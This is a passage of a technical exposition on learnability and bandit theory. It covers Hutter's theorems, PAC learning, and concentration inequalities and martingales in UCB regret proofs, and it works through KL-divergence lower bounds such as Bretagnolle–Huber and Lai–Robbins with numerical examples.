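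Hutter's first theorem uses a different policy for each lifespan, which Hutter considers a weakness. A second theorem gives one Bayes-optimal policy for all times, but it changes both the discounting and the benchmark. The discounting must make the agent more farsighted as it ages. If step k has weight 1/k², for example, an agent of age k has about half of its remaining weight on the next k steps. Geometric discounting with a fixed γ doesn't meet this requirement. The agent always looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so the reward it loses by exploring never shrinks relative to the future reward at stake. The benchmark is the best that the agent can still achieve from its current history, so an agent already in hell satisfies it.

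### Comparison with supervised learning

The word "learnable" has an older meaning in supervised learning, where a learner receives n labelled examples, drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and must find a rule for labelling new ones. Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule mislabels at most a share ε of new examples. PAC learnability is a uniform notion because the same n, depending only on ε and δ, must work for every distribution and every true rule in the class. The smallest such n is the sample complexity.

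For yes-or-no labels, sample complexity depends mainly on the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is greater than c" have VC dimension 1. They can give any single point either label, but they can never label the smaller of two points yes and the larger one no. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) gives a standard bound for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on its examples, when some rule in the class is perfect. For VC dimension d, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

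(d/n) ln(n/d) + (1/n) ln(1/δ).

With d = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this expression is about 0.012. Under standard conditions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Whether a class is countable does not determine whether it is PAC learnable. There are uncountably many threshold rules, but they are easy to learn. The rules that output yes on some finite set of whole numbers and no on all others form a countable class, but they can label any finite set of whole numbers in every possible way, so the class has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable. It becomes learnable if the sample size may depend on the true rule. The limit definition for agents is closer to this weaker notion than to PAC learnability.

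In the supervised counterpart of the heaven-and-hell pair, the learner must decide which of two opposite rules is true. This class of two rules has VC dimension 1, and one example is enough to decide between them. A supervised learner's guesses don't affect the examples it receives, and only its final rule counts. An agent's regret includes everything that happens while it learns, and its actions also affect what it can later observe and achieve. A finite VC dimension therefore doesn't make a class of environments learnable.

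*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) lets the data distribution vary within a credal set instead of assuming it is fixed. One can infer this set from several training sets. The paper derives error bounds that generalize the classical ones, and some of them do not assume realizability. The learner still takes no actions that could change its later data, so the theory can allow for an imprecise distribution without dealing with traps.

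### What carries over to laws

For laws, worst-case expected loss replaces expected loss, and maximin regret replaces ordinary regret. The proof of the finite-subset theorem still works without changes because it uses only the regrets and their limits. The proof for Bayes-optimal policies also requires that regret lie between 0 and 1 and that the benchmark not depend on the policy. Maximin regret meets both conditions. So if a countable class of laws is learnable, the policies that minimize the prior-weighted average of worst-case expected losses learn it, for any prior that gives every law positive weight.

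Compactness and continuity are needed to show that such minimizing policies exist. A function on an infinite set may have no lowest value, as when there are infinitely many arms and arm k has a loss of 1/k. A continuous function on a compact set always has a lowest value. (In the spaces used here, a set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set.) With finitely many actions and observations, the set of policies and the set of distributions over infinite histories are both compact. Any closed set of these distributions is also compact, so Murphy always has a worst distribution to choose.

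Continuity follows from discounting. Two policies that agree for the first T steps produce the same distribution over those steps in any environment, so their expected losses differ by at most γ^T. Their worst-case losses under a law also differ by at most γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this bound is about 0.00004.

The learning result would still hold without an exact minimum. We could choose policies whose average worst-case loss is within 1 − γ of the lowest possible value. Step 3 would then add at most 1 − γ to the Bayesian regret, and this term goes to 0 as γ → 1. Hutter's theorem about a single policy for all times is harder to adapt. Its proof tracks the posterior weight of the true environment. That weight depends on the probability of the observed history, which a law may not determine.

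These theorems still need some finite classes that are known to be learnable. For infra-bandits, it is enough for the agent to play the arm with the lowest average loss so far and try the others occasionally, less and less often but without ever stopping. Suppose that under the true law the arm with the best guarantee has an expected loss of at most c. However Murphy behaves, the average loss on this arm will, with high probability, eventually be at most slightly above c. Murphy can make another arm look better for a while and then make it worse, but the agent leaves that arm once its average loss rises above another arm's. The agent's overall average loss therefore ends up at most slightly above c, so every countable class of infra-bandits is learnable, as claimed. The policy doesn't depend on the list of laws, so with finitely many arms it learns uncountable classes as well.

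Using laws instead of environments does not remove traps. An environment is a law that leaves nothing unspecified, so the heaven-and-hell pair is also an unlearnable class of laws. Suppose instead that a single law permits both environments. If Murphy knows the policy but can't predict the agent's coin tosses, the worst-case loss is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is at least 1/2. The class containing only this law is learnable, and an agent that tosses a fair coin has zero maximin regret even though it still goes to hell half the time.

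## Concentration inequalities and martingales in regret upper bounds

The argument that every countable class of infra-bandits is learnable relied on a lever's average loss settling near its expected value "with high probability". To prove a regret bound at a stated rate, we need to know how high that probability is after a given number of pulls. Concentration inequalities bound this probability, and martingales keep the bound valid when the agent's choices determine which data it collects. The regret proof for the UCB algorithm uses both and is short enough to check in full.

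### Hoeffding's inequality

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ, and let Sₙ be the sum of the deviations Xₜ − μ. We want to bound the probability that Sₙ ≥ nε, meaning that the average reward exceeds μ by at least ε. The exponential-moment method does this by applying Markov's inequality to e^{λSₙ}.

1. For any λ > 0, the event Sₙ ≥ nε is the same as e^{λSₙ} ≥ e^{λnε}. By Markov's inequality its probability is at most e^{−λnε} times the expected value of e^{λSₙ}.
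2. Because the rewards are independent, this expected value is a product of n factors, each the expected value of e^{λ(X−μ)}.
3. Each factor is at most e^{λ²/8}. To see this, let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of the factor. Then ψ(0) = 0, and ψ′(0) = 0 because X − μ has mean zero. The second derivative ψ″(λ) is the variance of X after reweighting each value x by e^{λx}. A variable between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4 under any weights, so ψ(λ) ≤ λ²/8.
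4. The probability is therefore at most e^{nλ²/8 − λnε}. The best choice is λ = 4ε, which gives Hoeffding's inequality: *the average exceeds μ by ε or more with probability at most e^{−2nε²}.*

The same bound holds for averages that are too low. After 1,000 pulls, a lever's average is too high by at least 0.1 with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁹. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a bound of 0.025. If we set the first bound equal to δ and solve for ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the mean is below the average plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this margin is 0.048.

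*Bandit Algorithms*, the standard textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári, states its theorems for a wider class of rewards, called σ-subgaussian. A reward X with mean μ is σ-subgaussian if the expected value of e^{λ(X−μ)} is at most e^{λ²σ²/2} for every λ. Step 3 shows that rewards in [0, 1] are ½-subgaussian, while the book's UCB theorems assume σ = 1, so their constants change on our scale.

The central limit theorem predicts similar tails, but only in the limit. An earlier draft of Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* (2018) gives a case where relying on it would be a mistake. If each pull of a lever gives a reward with probability 1/n, the number of rewards after n pulls stays close to a Poisson distribution with mean one as n grows, and does not approach a normal distribution.

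### What Hoeffding's inequality can do alone

Suppose an agent pulls each of two levers m times and then commits to the one with the better average. The number of pulls is fixed in advance, so the rewards from each lever are independent samples and Hoeffding's argument applies directly. If the levers differ by Δ, the agent commits to the wrong one with probability at most e^{−mΔ²}, and its regret over T steps is at most

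mΔ + TΔe^{−mΔ²}.

With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.5, the best choice is m = 31 and the bound is about 18. But if the gap is really 0.05, the same m gives a bound of 464, close to the regret of 500 from always pulling the wrong lever. An agent that doesn't know the gap can set m to about T^{2/3}, which gives worst-case regret of order T^{2/3}. To reduce this to order √T, up to logarithms, the agent has to use the rewards it observes to decide how long to explore, so its data are no longer a fixed number of independent samples.

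### Data the agent chose to collect

Suppose a bird tries a lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the first pull gives nothing, the bird stops. Otherwise it pulls exactly once more. Its average reward is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so the expected average is 0.375, below the true mean of 0.5. The average is biased because the bird stops sooner after bad luck, so a low early average tends to go uncorrected.

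The sum of deviations, by contrast, is −0.5 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. Its mean is zero because the bird knows only the past when it decides whether to pull, and given the past the next deviation has mean zero. The filtration is the growing record of everything the agent has seen. A running sum whose next change has mean zero given this record is a martingale.

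Some such condition is necessary. If a bird pulls a lever once and writes the same result down 1,000 times, each entry has the right distribution, but the average is no more accurate than a single pull. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality replaces independence with the martingale condition. Suppose that, given the past, each change Dₜ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Then D₁ + … + Dₙ is at least nε with probability at most e^{−2nε²}, as before. Only step 2 of the proof changes. We condition on everything before the last change, and that change then contributes a factor of at most e^{λ²/8}. We do the same for the change before it, and so on back to the first.

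This extension lets the reward distribution depend on the whole history, provided that each arm's mean stays fixed. Kosoy remarks in a footnote that it only worsens the coefficients in the regret bounds. For rewards in [0, 1], the coefficients need not get worse, because a reward's deviation from its fixed mean still lies in an interval of length 1. If a law only guarantees that the mean is at least c, the same argument bounds the chance that the average falls far below c. The learnability argument for infra-bandits relied on this bound.

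### Stopping times

The step at which the bird gives up is a stopping time, a random time that the agent can recognize when it arrives. Formally, whether it has arrived by step t must depend only on the record up to step t. The step on which the bird gets its hundredth seed is a stopping time, but the step just before its first miss isn't, because the bird would have to foresee the miss.

Doob's optional stopping theorem states that a martingale has the same expected value at a stopping time as at the start, under any of several conditions. One sufficient condition is that the stopping time has a fixed upper limit. Another is that its expected value is finite and the martingale's expected step sizes stay bounded. Without such conditions, the two expected values can differ. For example, a gambler who bets a dollar on each toss of a fair coin and stops when a dollar ahead will, with probability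 one, eventually stop with a profit. The theorem doesn't apply here because the expected waiting time is infinite.

Choosing when to stop based on the data can make a confidence bound fail, even though it can't change the mean of the sum. Suppose an experimenter checks the average after every pull and stops as soon as it exceeds μ by more than the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Lattimore and Szepesvári set the Gaussian version of this as an exercise, in which the bound fails with probability one. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum's largest fluctuations grow like √(n ln ln n), slightly faster than the √n that the margin allows. The failure may take a very long time (ln ln n reaches ln(1/δ) at about 485 million pulls when δ is 0.05), but it means that a random number of pulls can't be treated as if it were fixed.

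### The regret bound for UCB

After nᵢ pulls of arm i, UCB gives the arm an index equal to its average reward plus a bonus of √(ln T/nᵢ). An arm with no pulls has an infinite index. At each step the agent pulls the arm with the highest index. For example, with T = 10,000, an arm with an average of 0.78 after 400 pulls has an index of 0.93, and one with an average of 0.5 after 40 pulls has an index of 0.98. The agent pulls the second arm, but if its average stays at 0.5, about ten more pulls bring its index below the first arm's.

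Let arm 1 be the best, with mean μ₁, and let arm i have mean μᵢ = μ₁ − Δᵢ. *The expected regret of UCB over T steps is at most the sum of 4 ln T/Δᵢ + 3Δᵢ over the arms with Δᵢ > 0.*

1. Each pull of arm i adds Δᵢ to the regret. Grouping the steps by arm, the expected regret is the sum of Δᵢ times the expected number of pulls of arm i. It is therefore enough to show that a bad arm gets few pulls.
2. Let u be the smallest whole number that is at least 4 ln T/Δᵢ². The good event for arm i has two parts. For every s from 1 to T, the average of arm 1's first s rewards is above μ₁ − √(ln T/s), and the average of arm i's first u rewards is below μᵢ + Δᵢ/2.
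3. On the good event, arm i gets at most u pulls. The first part keeps arm 1's index above μ₁ at all times. Once arm i has had u pulls, its bonus is at most Δᵢ/2, so its index is below μᵢ + Δᵢ/2 + Δᵢ/2 = μ₁. The agent therefore prefers arm 1 to arm i. Arm i's index can't change until the agent pulls it again, so the agent never does.
4. The good event rarely fails. For one fixed s, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that arm 1's average is too low by e^{−2 ln T} = 1/T². Adding this over all T values of s gives at most 1/T. The second part fails with probability at most e^{−uΔᵢ²/2}, which is at most 1/T².
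5. If the good event fails, arm i still gets at most T pulls. Its expected number of pulls is therefore at most u + T(1/T + 1/T²), which is at most 4 ln T/Δᵢ² + 3. Multiplying by Δᵢ and adding over the arms gives the result. (If u exceeds T, the bound on the number of pulls is trivially true.)

Step 4 deals with the random number of pulls. We can treat each arm's rewards as a column of independent entries fixed in advance, with the sth pull revealing the sth entry. The agent's choices determine how many entries it reads, but don't change their values. For each fixed s, the average of the first s entries is therefore an average of s independent samples. The union bound then covers every possible number of pulls, because the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. If the rewards depend on the history, the sth pull happens at a stopping time, and applying Azuma–Hoeffding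 along the successive pulls gives the same probabilities.

To remove the gaps, we apply the threshold argument from Slivkins. For any threshold ε, it now bounds the regret by εT + 4K ln T/ε plus three times the sum of the gaps. With ε = 2√(K ln T/T), the regret is at most

4√(KT ln T) + 3(Δ₁ + … + Δ_K).

### Constants and numbers

For 1-subgaussian rewards, Lattimore and Szepesvári's gap-dependent bound contains 16 ln T/Δᵢ, and their gap-free bound contains 8√(KT ln T). These agree with the constants above because doubling a reward in [0, 1] makes it 1-subgaussian and doubles the gaps and the regret. In terms of the original rewards, 16 and 8 both become 4.

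The additive term needs a small correction. Kosoy restates the theorems for rewards in [−1, 1] with 3K in place of three times the sum of the gaps. On that scale the gaps can add up to 2(K − 1), so after rescaling, the book's theorem gives an additive term of 3(K − 1) instead of the 1.5K in the bounds quoted earlier. For three arms, the correction adds at most 1.5 to a bound of about 25,800.

For two arms and 10,000 steps, the book's gap-free bound is about 3,430, or about 1,720 for rewards in [0, 1]. The gap-dependent bounds vary much more.

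| Gap | Largest possible regret | Gap-dependent bound, 1-subgaussian rewards | Gap-dependent bound, rewards in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 296 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,474 | 369 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 14,737 | 3,684 |

At a gap of 0.01, the gap-dependent bound (on either scale) and the gap-free bound are both vacuous, because pulling the wrong arm at every step would give a regret of only 100. With two arms, the gap-free bound is never the best available. On the book's scale, the smaller of the trivial bound ΔT and the gap-dependent bound peaks at about 1,214, at a gap of 0.12. The gap-free proof loses a factor of 2 by adding the regret from small-gap and large-gap arms, although a single bad arm can be only one of these, and another factor of √2 by counting two bad arms instead of one.

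The rates are close to the best possible, as lower bounds will show, but an algorithm's regret can be much lower than its guarantee. In a simulation with two Gaussian arms and 1,000 steps, Lattimore and Szepesvári compared UCB with an explore-then-commit agent that had the optimal m for each gap. That agent did only slightly better than UCB, which didn't use the gap.

### Bounds that hold at every time

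UCB as defined above requires T as an input, but a discounted agent has no such number, and the conversion from steps to discounts required a regret bound at every T. Lattimore and Szepesvári remove the need for T by replacing the bonus at step t with √(ln f(t)/(2nᵢ)) on our scale, where f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)². The regret at every T is then at most a constant multiple of √(KT ln T), plus a constant multiple of the sum of the gaps. The normalized discounted regret is therefore at most of order √(K(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))), so the class of all bandits with K arms is uniformly learnable with one policy for all discount factors. For a fixed bandit, the leading term of the gap-dependent bound also falls to ln T/(2Δᵢ), an eighth of its previous value.

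A cruder method is to restart the original algorithm with horizons 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the original bound is C√T, this doubling trick multiplies it by at most about 3.4, but at each restart the agent discards everything it has learned.

Another way to get such bounds is to make the confidence intervals valid at all times. A confidence sequence gives an interval for each number of samples n, and all the intervals contain the mean simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. We can construct one with the union bound by allowing a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)) at each n. These probabilities sum to δ, and the margin becomes √(ln(n(n + 1)/δ)/(2n)). At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.096, twice the margin needed for an interval that is valid only at that n.

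Adding up the separate chances is wasteful, because averages at neighbouring times are nearly equal and tend to fail together. A maximal inequality avoids the sum. A supermartingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is no larger than its present value. If it is never negative and starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. (To prove this, stop it when it first reaches 1/δ and apply optional stopping.) For a sum of deviations Sₙ, the quantity

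exp(λSₙ − λ²n/8)

is such a supermartingale for every λ. With λ = 4ε, the maximal inequality shows that the bound e^{−2nε²} covers the event that the sum reaches nε at *any* time up to n, so protection over the whole period costs nothing extra.

One value of λ gives a tight bound only near one value of n. The method of mixtures therefore averages the supermartingale over a bell-shaped distribution of λ, which leaves another supermartingale. With a suitable distribution, working out the average shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, at every n,

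Sₙ²/(n + 1) ≤ ½ ln(1/δ) + ¼ ln(n + 1).

At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 the margin is 0.064, and it covers errors in both directions at all times.

### Linear bandits and confidence ellipsoids

The bounds so far grow with the number of arms, so they are useless when there are infinitely many. In a linear bandit each arm is a vector x with D coordinates, and its expected reward is the inner product x·θ for an unknown vector θ. Pulling one arm now gives information about others. The agent estimates θ by least squares and keeps track of the matrix

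V = V₀ + x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …,

where V₀ is a fixed starting matrix. V records how much the agent has explored in each direction. The confidence set is an ellipsoid containing every θ′ whose difference d from the estimate satisfies dᵀVd ≤ β. It is narrow in directions that the agent has explored often and long in the others. After 100 pulls along one axis and 4 along another, it is about five times as long in the second direction. The agent then pulls the arm with the highest reward under any θ′ in the ellipsoid. If the arms are the coordinate axes, V is essentially a list of pull counts, and the bonus for arm i is about √(β/nᵢ), as in UCB.

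The difficulty is to choose β, because V depends on the agent's random choices. A self-normalized bound measures the noise on a scale that the data themselves set. Let S be the sum of the vectors xₜ, each multiplied by the noise in its reward. The method of mixtures works in D dimensions too, and shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

SᵀV⁻¹S ≤ ½ ln(1/δ) + ¼ ln(det V/det V₀).

With one arm of length 1 and V₀ = 1, this is the previous inequality. Suppose θ and all the arms have length at most 1, and let V₀ be the identity matrix. The error in the estimate comes from S and from V₀, so √β can be 1 plus the square root of the right-hand side.

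The determinant also controls the regret. If θ lies in the ellipsoid, pulling xₜ costs at most 2√β·wₜ, where wₜ² = xₜᵀV⁻¹xₜ measures how unfamiliar the direction is. Each pull multiplies det V by 1 + wₜ², and after T pulls det V is at most (1 + T/D)^D. The squares wₜ² therefore add up to at most 2D ln(1 + T/D). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total regret on the good event is at most

2√β·√(2DT ln(1 + T/D)),

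which is of order D√T ln T. The number of arms doesn't appear.

For D = 2, T = 10,000 and δ = 1/T, this comes to about 4,640, less than half the largest possible regret. An older theorem by Dani, Hayes and Kakade, which Kosoy quotes, gives D√(768T(ln T)³) + 1 on our scale. That is about 155,000 in the same example, and with D = 2 the bound stays vacuous until about 14 million steps. The two bounds grow at rates that differ only by a factor of √(ln T), so nearly all of this improvement is in the constants.

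Kosoy also quotes a bound for this algorithm that grows like D²(ln T)³/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best and next-best extreme points of the set of arms. The bound applies when the arms form a polygon with a unique best corner. A disc has extreme points arbitrarily close to the best one, so the gap is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that when playing one arm gives information about others, an optimistic agent may avoid a low-reward arm that would be very informative. If some arms give no information about their own rewards, optimism may not even achieve sublinear regret.

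### Checking a proof

*Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (Faber, 2025) formalizes UCB's probabilistic guarantees and regret bounds in a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step. Without a proof assistant, a reader can find many errors in a proposed regret proof by asking three questions.

1. What is the filtration? The proof should specify what the agent knows when it acts, and the noise must have mean zero given that knowledge and the chosen action. A proof that puts the random pull count nᵢ directly into Hoeffding's inequality fails here.
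2. Which event has high probability? It must cover every time at which the algorithm relies on it. An interval that is valid at each separate time, with probability 0.95, may still fail at some time with probability one.
3. Where does the proof pay for failure? UCB's good event fails with probability at most 1/T + 1/T², and failure costs at most T pulls, so the payment is at most two pulls per bad arm. If each interval could fail with probability 1/T instead of 1/T², the union bound would add up to 1 and prove nothing. Without a fixed horizon, the failure probabilities must have a finite sum over all time. This is why f(t) contains the factor (ln t)²: the sum of 1/t diverges, but the sum of 1/(t(ln t)²) doesn't.

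## Change of measure and lower bounds on regret

UCB guarantees regret of order √(KT ln T), but this leaves open whether a better algorithm could achieve ln T in the worst case, or even a constant. To rule this out, we need an argument that covers every policy.

Suppose lever 1 gives a seed with probability 0.5 and lever 2 with probability either 0.49 or 0.51. In 100 pulls, lever 2 gives 49 or 51 seeds on average, but chance typically moves the count by about 5. For the first few hundred steps, the bird sees much the same data in both cases, and since its policy depends only on the data, it behaves in much the same way. It loses about 0.01 seeds per step if it mostly pulls lever 2 in the 0.49 case or lever 1 in the 0.51 case, and no policy can avoid both losses until the data start to differ.

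Lattimore and Szepesvári name two requirements for such a pair of environments. The first, "competition", is that behaviour that is good in one environment must be bad in the other. The second, "similarity", is that the data from the two environments must be hard to tell apart. A larger gap between the levers increases competition but reduces similarity, so we keep the gap as a variable and choose its value at the end of the proof.

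Statisticians call the technique a change of measure. If a history h has probability p(h) in one environment and q(h) in the other, weighting each history by q(h)/p(h) turns an average over the first environment into an average over the second. When this ratio is usually close to one, the two averages are close too.

### Information per pull

KL divergence is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

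KL(P, Q) = the sum over outcomes x of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero if P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. For levers that give a reward with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51, it is 0.0008. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means Δ apart, it is Δ²/2. The order of P and Q matters. If P is a lever that never gives a reward and Q is one that does so 1% of the time, the divergence is only 0.01, because each pull without a reward is weak evidence against Q. If P and Q are swapped, it is infinite, because a single reward rules out the lever that never gives one.

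Now let one policy face two bandits for T steps. Arm i has reward distribution Pᵢ in the base bandit and Pᵢ′ in the altered one, and nᵢ is the number of times the policy pulls it. *The KL divergence between the two distributions over whole histories is the sum over arms of E[nᵢ]·KL(Pᵢ, Pᵢ′), where E is the average in the base bandit.*

1. The probability of a history is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability of each action, and the arm's probability of each reward.
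2. The policy's factors are the same in both bandits, because they depend only on the history. They cancel in the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm becomes a sum of one term per step.
3. Given the past and the choice of arm i, the expected term in the base bandit is KL(Pᵢ, Pᵢ′). Adding up the steps gives the result.

However complicated the policy is, only its expected pull counts matter. If the bandits differ in a single arm, the agent can tell them apart only by pulling that arm.

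### The Bretagnolle–Huber and Pinsker inequalities

We next need to turn a small divergence into a probability of error. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality does this for any event A:

P(A) + Q(not A) ≥ ½e^{−KL(P, Q)}.

If A means "the agent decides that Q is true", the left side adds the chances of a wrong decision in the two environments.

1. Let m be the sum over outcomes of the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Every outcome lies either in A or outside it, so P(A) + Q(not A) ≥ m.
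2. Let M be the sum of the larger of the two. Since m + M = 2, M is at most 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of √(p(x)q(x)) is at most mM, and so at most 2m.
3. The sum of √(p(x)q(x)) is the expected value of √(q/p) under P. By Jensen's inequality it is at least e^{−KL(P, Q)/2}. Squaring gives 2m ≥ e^{−KL(P, Q)}.

(The sum in step 2 also determines the Hellinger distance, which replaces KL divergence in some lower bounds for more general problems.)

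Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between P(A) and Q(A) by √(KL/2), so the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − √(KL/2).

| KL divergence | Errors add up to at least (Bretagnolle–Huber) | Errors add up to at least (Pinsker) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0034 | no information |

Pinsker's inequality gives a better bound when the divergence is small, but its bound is trivial once the divergence reaches 2, while the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays positive. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), a slightly sharper form of Bretagnolle–Huber is better than Pinsker's inequality once the divergence exceeds about 1.59.

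Suppose the bird wants to tell 0.49 from 0.51 with at most a 1% chance of error either way. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of 2,400 pulls, and Bretagnolle–Huber raises it to about 4,020. Lecture slides by Lehéricy give a stronger bound by combining the decomposition over arm pulls with the fact that summarizing data cannot increase KL divergence. The divergence between the histories must then be at least that between coins with 1% and 99% chances of heads, which is about 4.5, so the bird needs at least about 5,630 pulls. The obvious rule of checking whether the average exceeds one half needs about 13,500.

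### A worst-case bound of order √(KT)

*For any policy, any K ≥ 2 and any T ≥ K − 1, there is a bandit with K arms on which the expected regret over T steps is at least √((K − 1)T)/27.* This is Lattimore and Szepesvári's version, in which rewards are normal with variance 1 and means between 0 and 1.

1. In the base bandit, arm 1 has mean Δ and every other arm has mean 0. Among the other arms, let i be the one that the policy pulls least often on average. The K − 1 arms share at most T pulls, so E[nᵢ] ≤ T/(K − 1).
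2. The altered bandit is the same except that arm i has mean 2Δ, which makes it the best arm.
3. Let A be the event that the agent pulls arm 1 at most T/2 times. In the base bandit, A costs at least TΔ/2. In the altered bandit, the agent loses at least TΔ/2 if A does not happen, since each pull of arm 1 loses Δ there.
4. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the two regrets therefore add up to at least (TΔ/4)e^{−KL}, where KL is the divergence between the histories.
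5. The bandits differ only in arm i, and each pull of it contributes (2Δ)²/2. The divergence is therefore at most 2TΔ²/(K − 1).
6. Now choose Δ to make TΔe^{−2TΔ²/(K−1)} as large as possible. The best value is Δ = ½√((K − 1)/T), which makes the exponent −½. The regrets then add up to at least 0.075√((K − 1)T), and the larger one is at least half of that.

The condition T ≥ K − 1 keeps the mean 2Δ from exceeding 1.

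Normal rewards can fall outside [0, 1], so the theorem doesn't cover our usual class. The same proof works for arms whose rewards are 0 or 1 with probabilities near one half, except that each pull of arm i contributes about 8Δ² to the KL divergence instead of 2Δ². With Δ = ¼√((K − 1)/T), the lower bound on regret is √((K − 1)T)/64 for every T ≥ 2(K − 1), and the 64 can be replaced by about 53 for long horizons.

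Slivkins proves a bound of the same order using a bandit in which one lever, picked uniformly at random, gives a reward with probability slightly above 1/2, and every other lever with probability exactly 1/2. Every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) *on average* over the choice of lever. This is stronger than showing that every algorithm does badly on some bandit, because it also gives a lower bound on Bayesian regret under a uniform prior.

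### The size of the remaining gap

For two arms and 10,000 steps, the lower bound with constant 1/27 is 3.7, while UCB's gap-free guarantee is about 3,400, more than 900 times as large. The extra √(ln T) in UCB's rate accounts for a factor of only about 3.

Both bounds are loose. In their work on partial monitoring, Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the minimax regret for adversarial bandits, whose rewards may change arbitrarily, is at most √(2KT). This bound also applies to ordinary bandits, and for two levers it equals 200.

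We can improve the lower bound with a better pair of bandits. Let the levers pay with probabilities 0.5 + Δ/2 and 0.5 − Δ/2, and let the other bandit swap them. Each pull of either lever now contributes only about 2Δ² to the divergence. Applying Pinsker's inequality at each step separately, we find that after t steps the chances of a wrong choice in the two bandits add up to at least 1 − Δ√t. Summing over all steps, the larger regret is at least

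½ΔT(1 − ⅔Δ√T),

and Δ = 0.75/√T makes this 0.1875√T.

| Bound for two levers and 10,000 steps, rewards in [0, 1] | Regret |
|---|---|
| UCB's gap-free guarantee | 1,720 |
| Upper bound √(2KT) | 200 |
| Lower bound from swapping the levers | 19 |
| Lower bound √(KT)/20, quoted by Kosoy | 7.1 |
| Lower bound from the textbook proof | 1.9 |

The best worst-case regret therefore lies between 19 and 200. UCB's guarantee is at least eight times too high, and the textbook lower bound is about ten times too low. Neither bound was meant to be tight. Their proofs are designed to find the rate at which regret grows, so they don't give good estimates of regret at a particular horizon.

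### The Lai–Robbins bound

The hard bandit in these proofs depends on T, and its gap shrinks as T grows. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins studied the case where the bandit stays fixed.

On a single bandit, a policy that always pulls the best arm has no regret, so to prove a lower bound we have to exclude policies that do well only by luck. A policy is consistent over a class if its regret on *every* bandit in the class grows more slowly than T^p for every p > 0. UCB is consistent. A policy that always pulls arm 1 is consistent only if arm 1 is best on every bandit in the class.

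Suppose the class lets each arm's distribution vary independently of the others. For an arm i that falls short of the best mean μ* by Δᵢ, let dᵢ be the smallest KL divergence (strictly, the infimum) from its distribution to one that the class allows for this arm and whose mean is above μ*. *For any consistent policy and any bandit in the class, regret divided by ln T is, in the limit, at least the sum of Δᵢ/dᵢ over the inferior arms.*

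To prove this, we change only arm i, so that its mean is slightly above μ* and the divergence between its old and new distributions is close to dᵢ. As before, the regrets on the base and altered bandits add up to at least a constant times Te^{−E[nᵢ]dᵢ}. For any p > 0, consistency keeps both regrets below T^p for large T, so E[nᵢ] must be at least about (1 − p)ln T/dᵢ. Pinsker's inequality would give only a trivial bound, because the total divergence E[nᵢ]dᵢ grows like ln T.

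For the bird's original levers, which pay with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the divergences from the two inferior levers to the best are 0.223 and 0.583. The lower bound is therefore (0.3/0.223 + 0.5/0.583) ln T, or about 2.2 ln T. The leading term for UCB with the improved bonus is 2.7 ln T, which leaves little room for improvement. At a million steps, the two expressions are about 30 and 37. The theorem concerns only the limit, so an algorithm with a regret of 20 at that point would not contradict it, and a consistent policy could even pull lever 1 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

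Lattimore and Szepesvári also give a version for finite T, which assumes a regret bound of CT^p on every Gaussian bandit instead of consistency. With p = ½, the leading term of the lower bound is about half the Lai–Robbins value. A policy that is close to minimax optimal therefore cannot do much better than UCB on any of these bandits.

The logarithmic and square-root bounds are compatible because the logarithmic bound holds for a fixed bandit as T grows, while the bandit in the √T bound is chosen after T and can depend on it. At 10,000 steps, the hard pair of levers has a gap of 0.0075. At 10¹² steps, the hard pair's gap is only 0.00000075, and the worst-case bound is 187,500. If the gap instead stays at 0.0075, the leading term of UCB's regret at 10¹² steps is only about 1,840.

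### How the class and the feedback matter

A worst-case lower bound shows that every policy with the stated feedback has at least a certain regret on some member of the class. The policy may still do very well on other members, and the bound may not hold for a smaller class.

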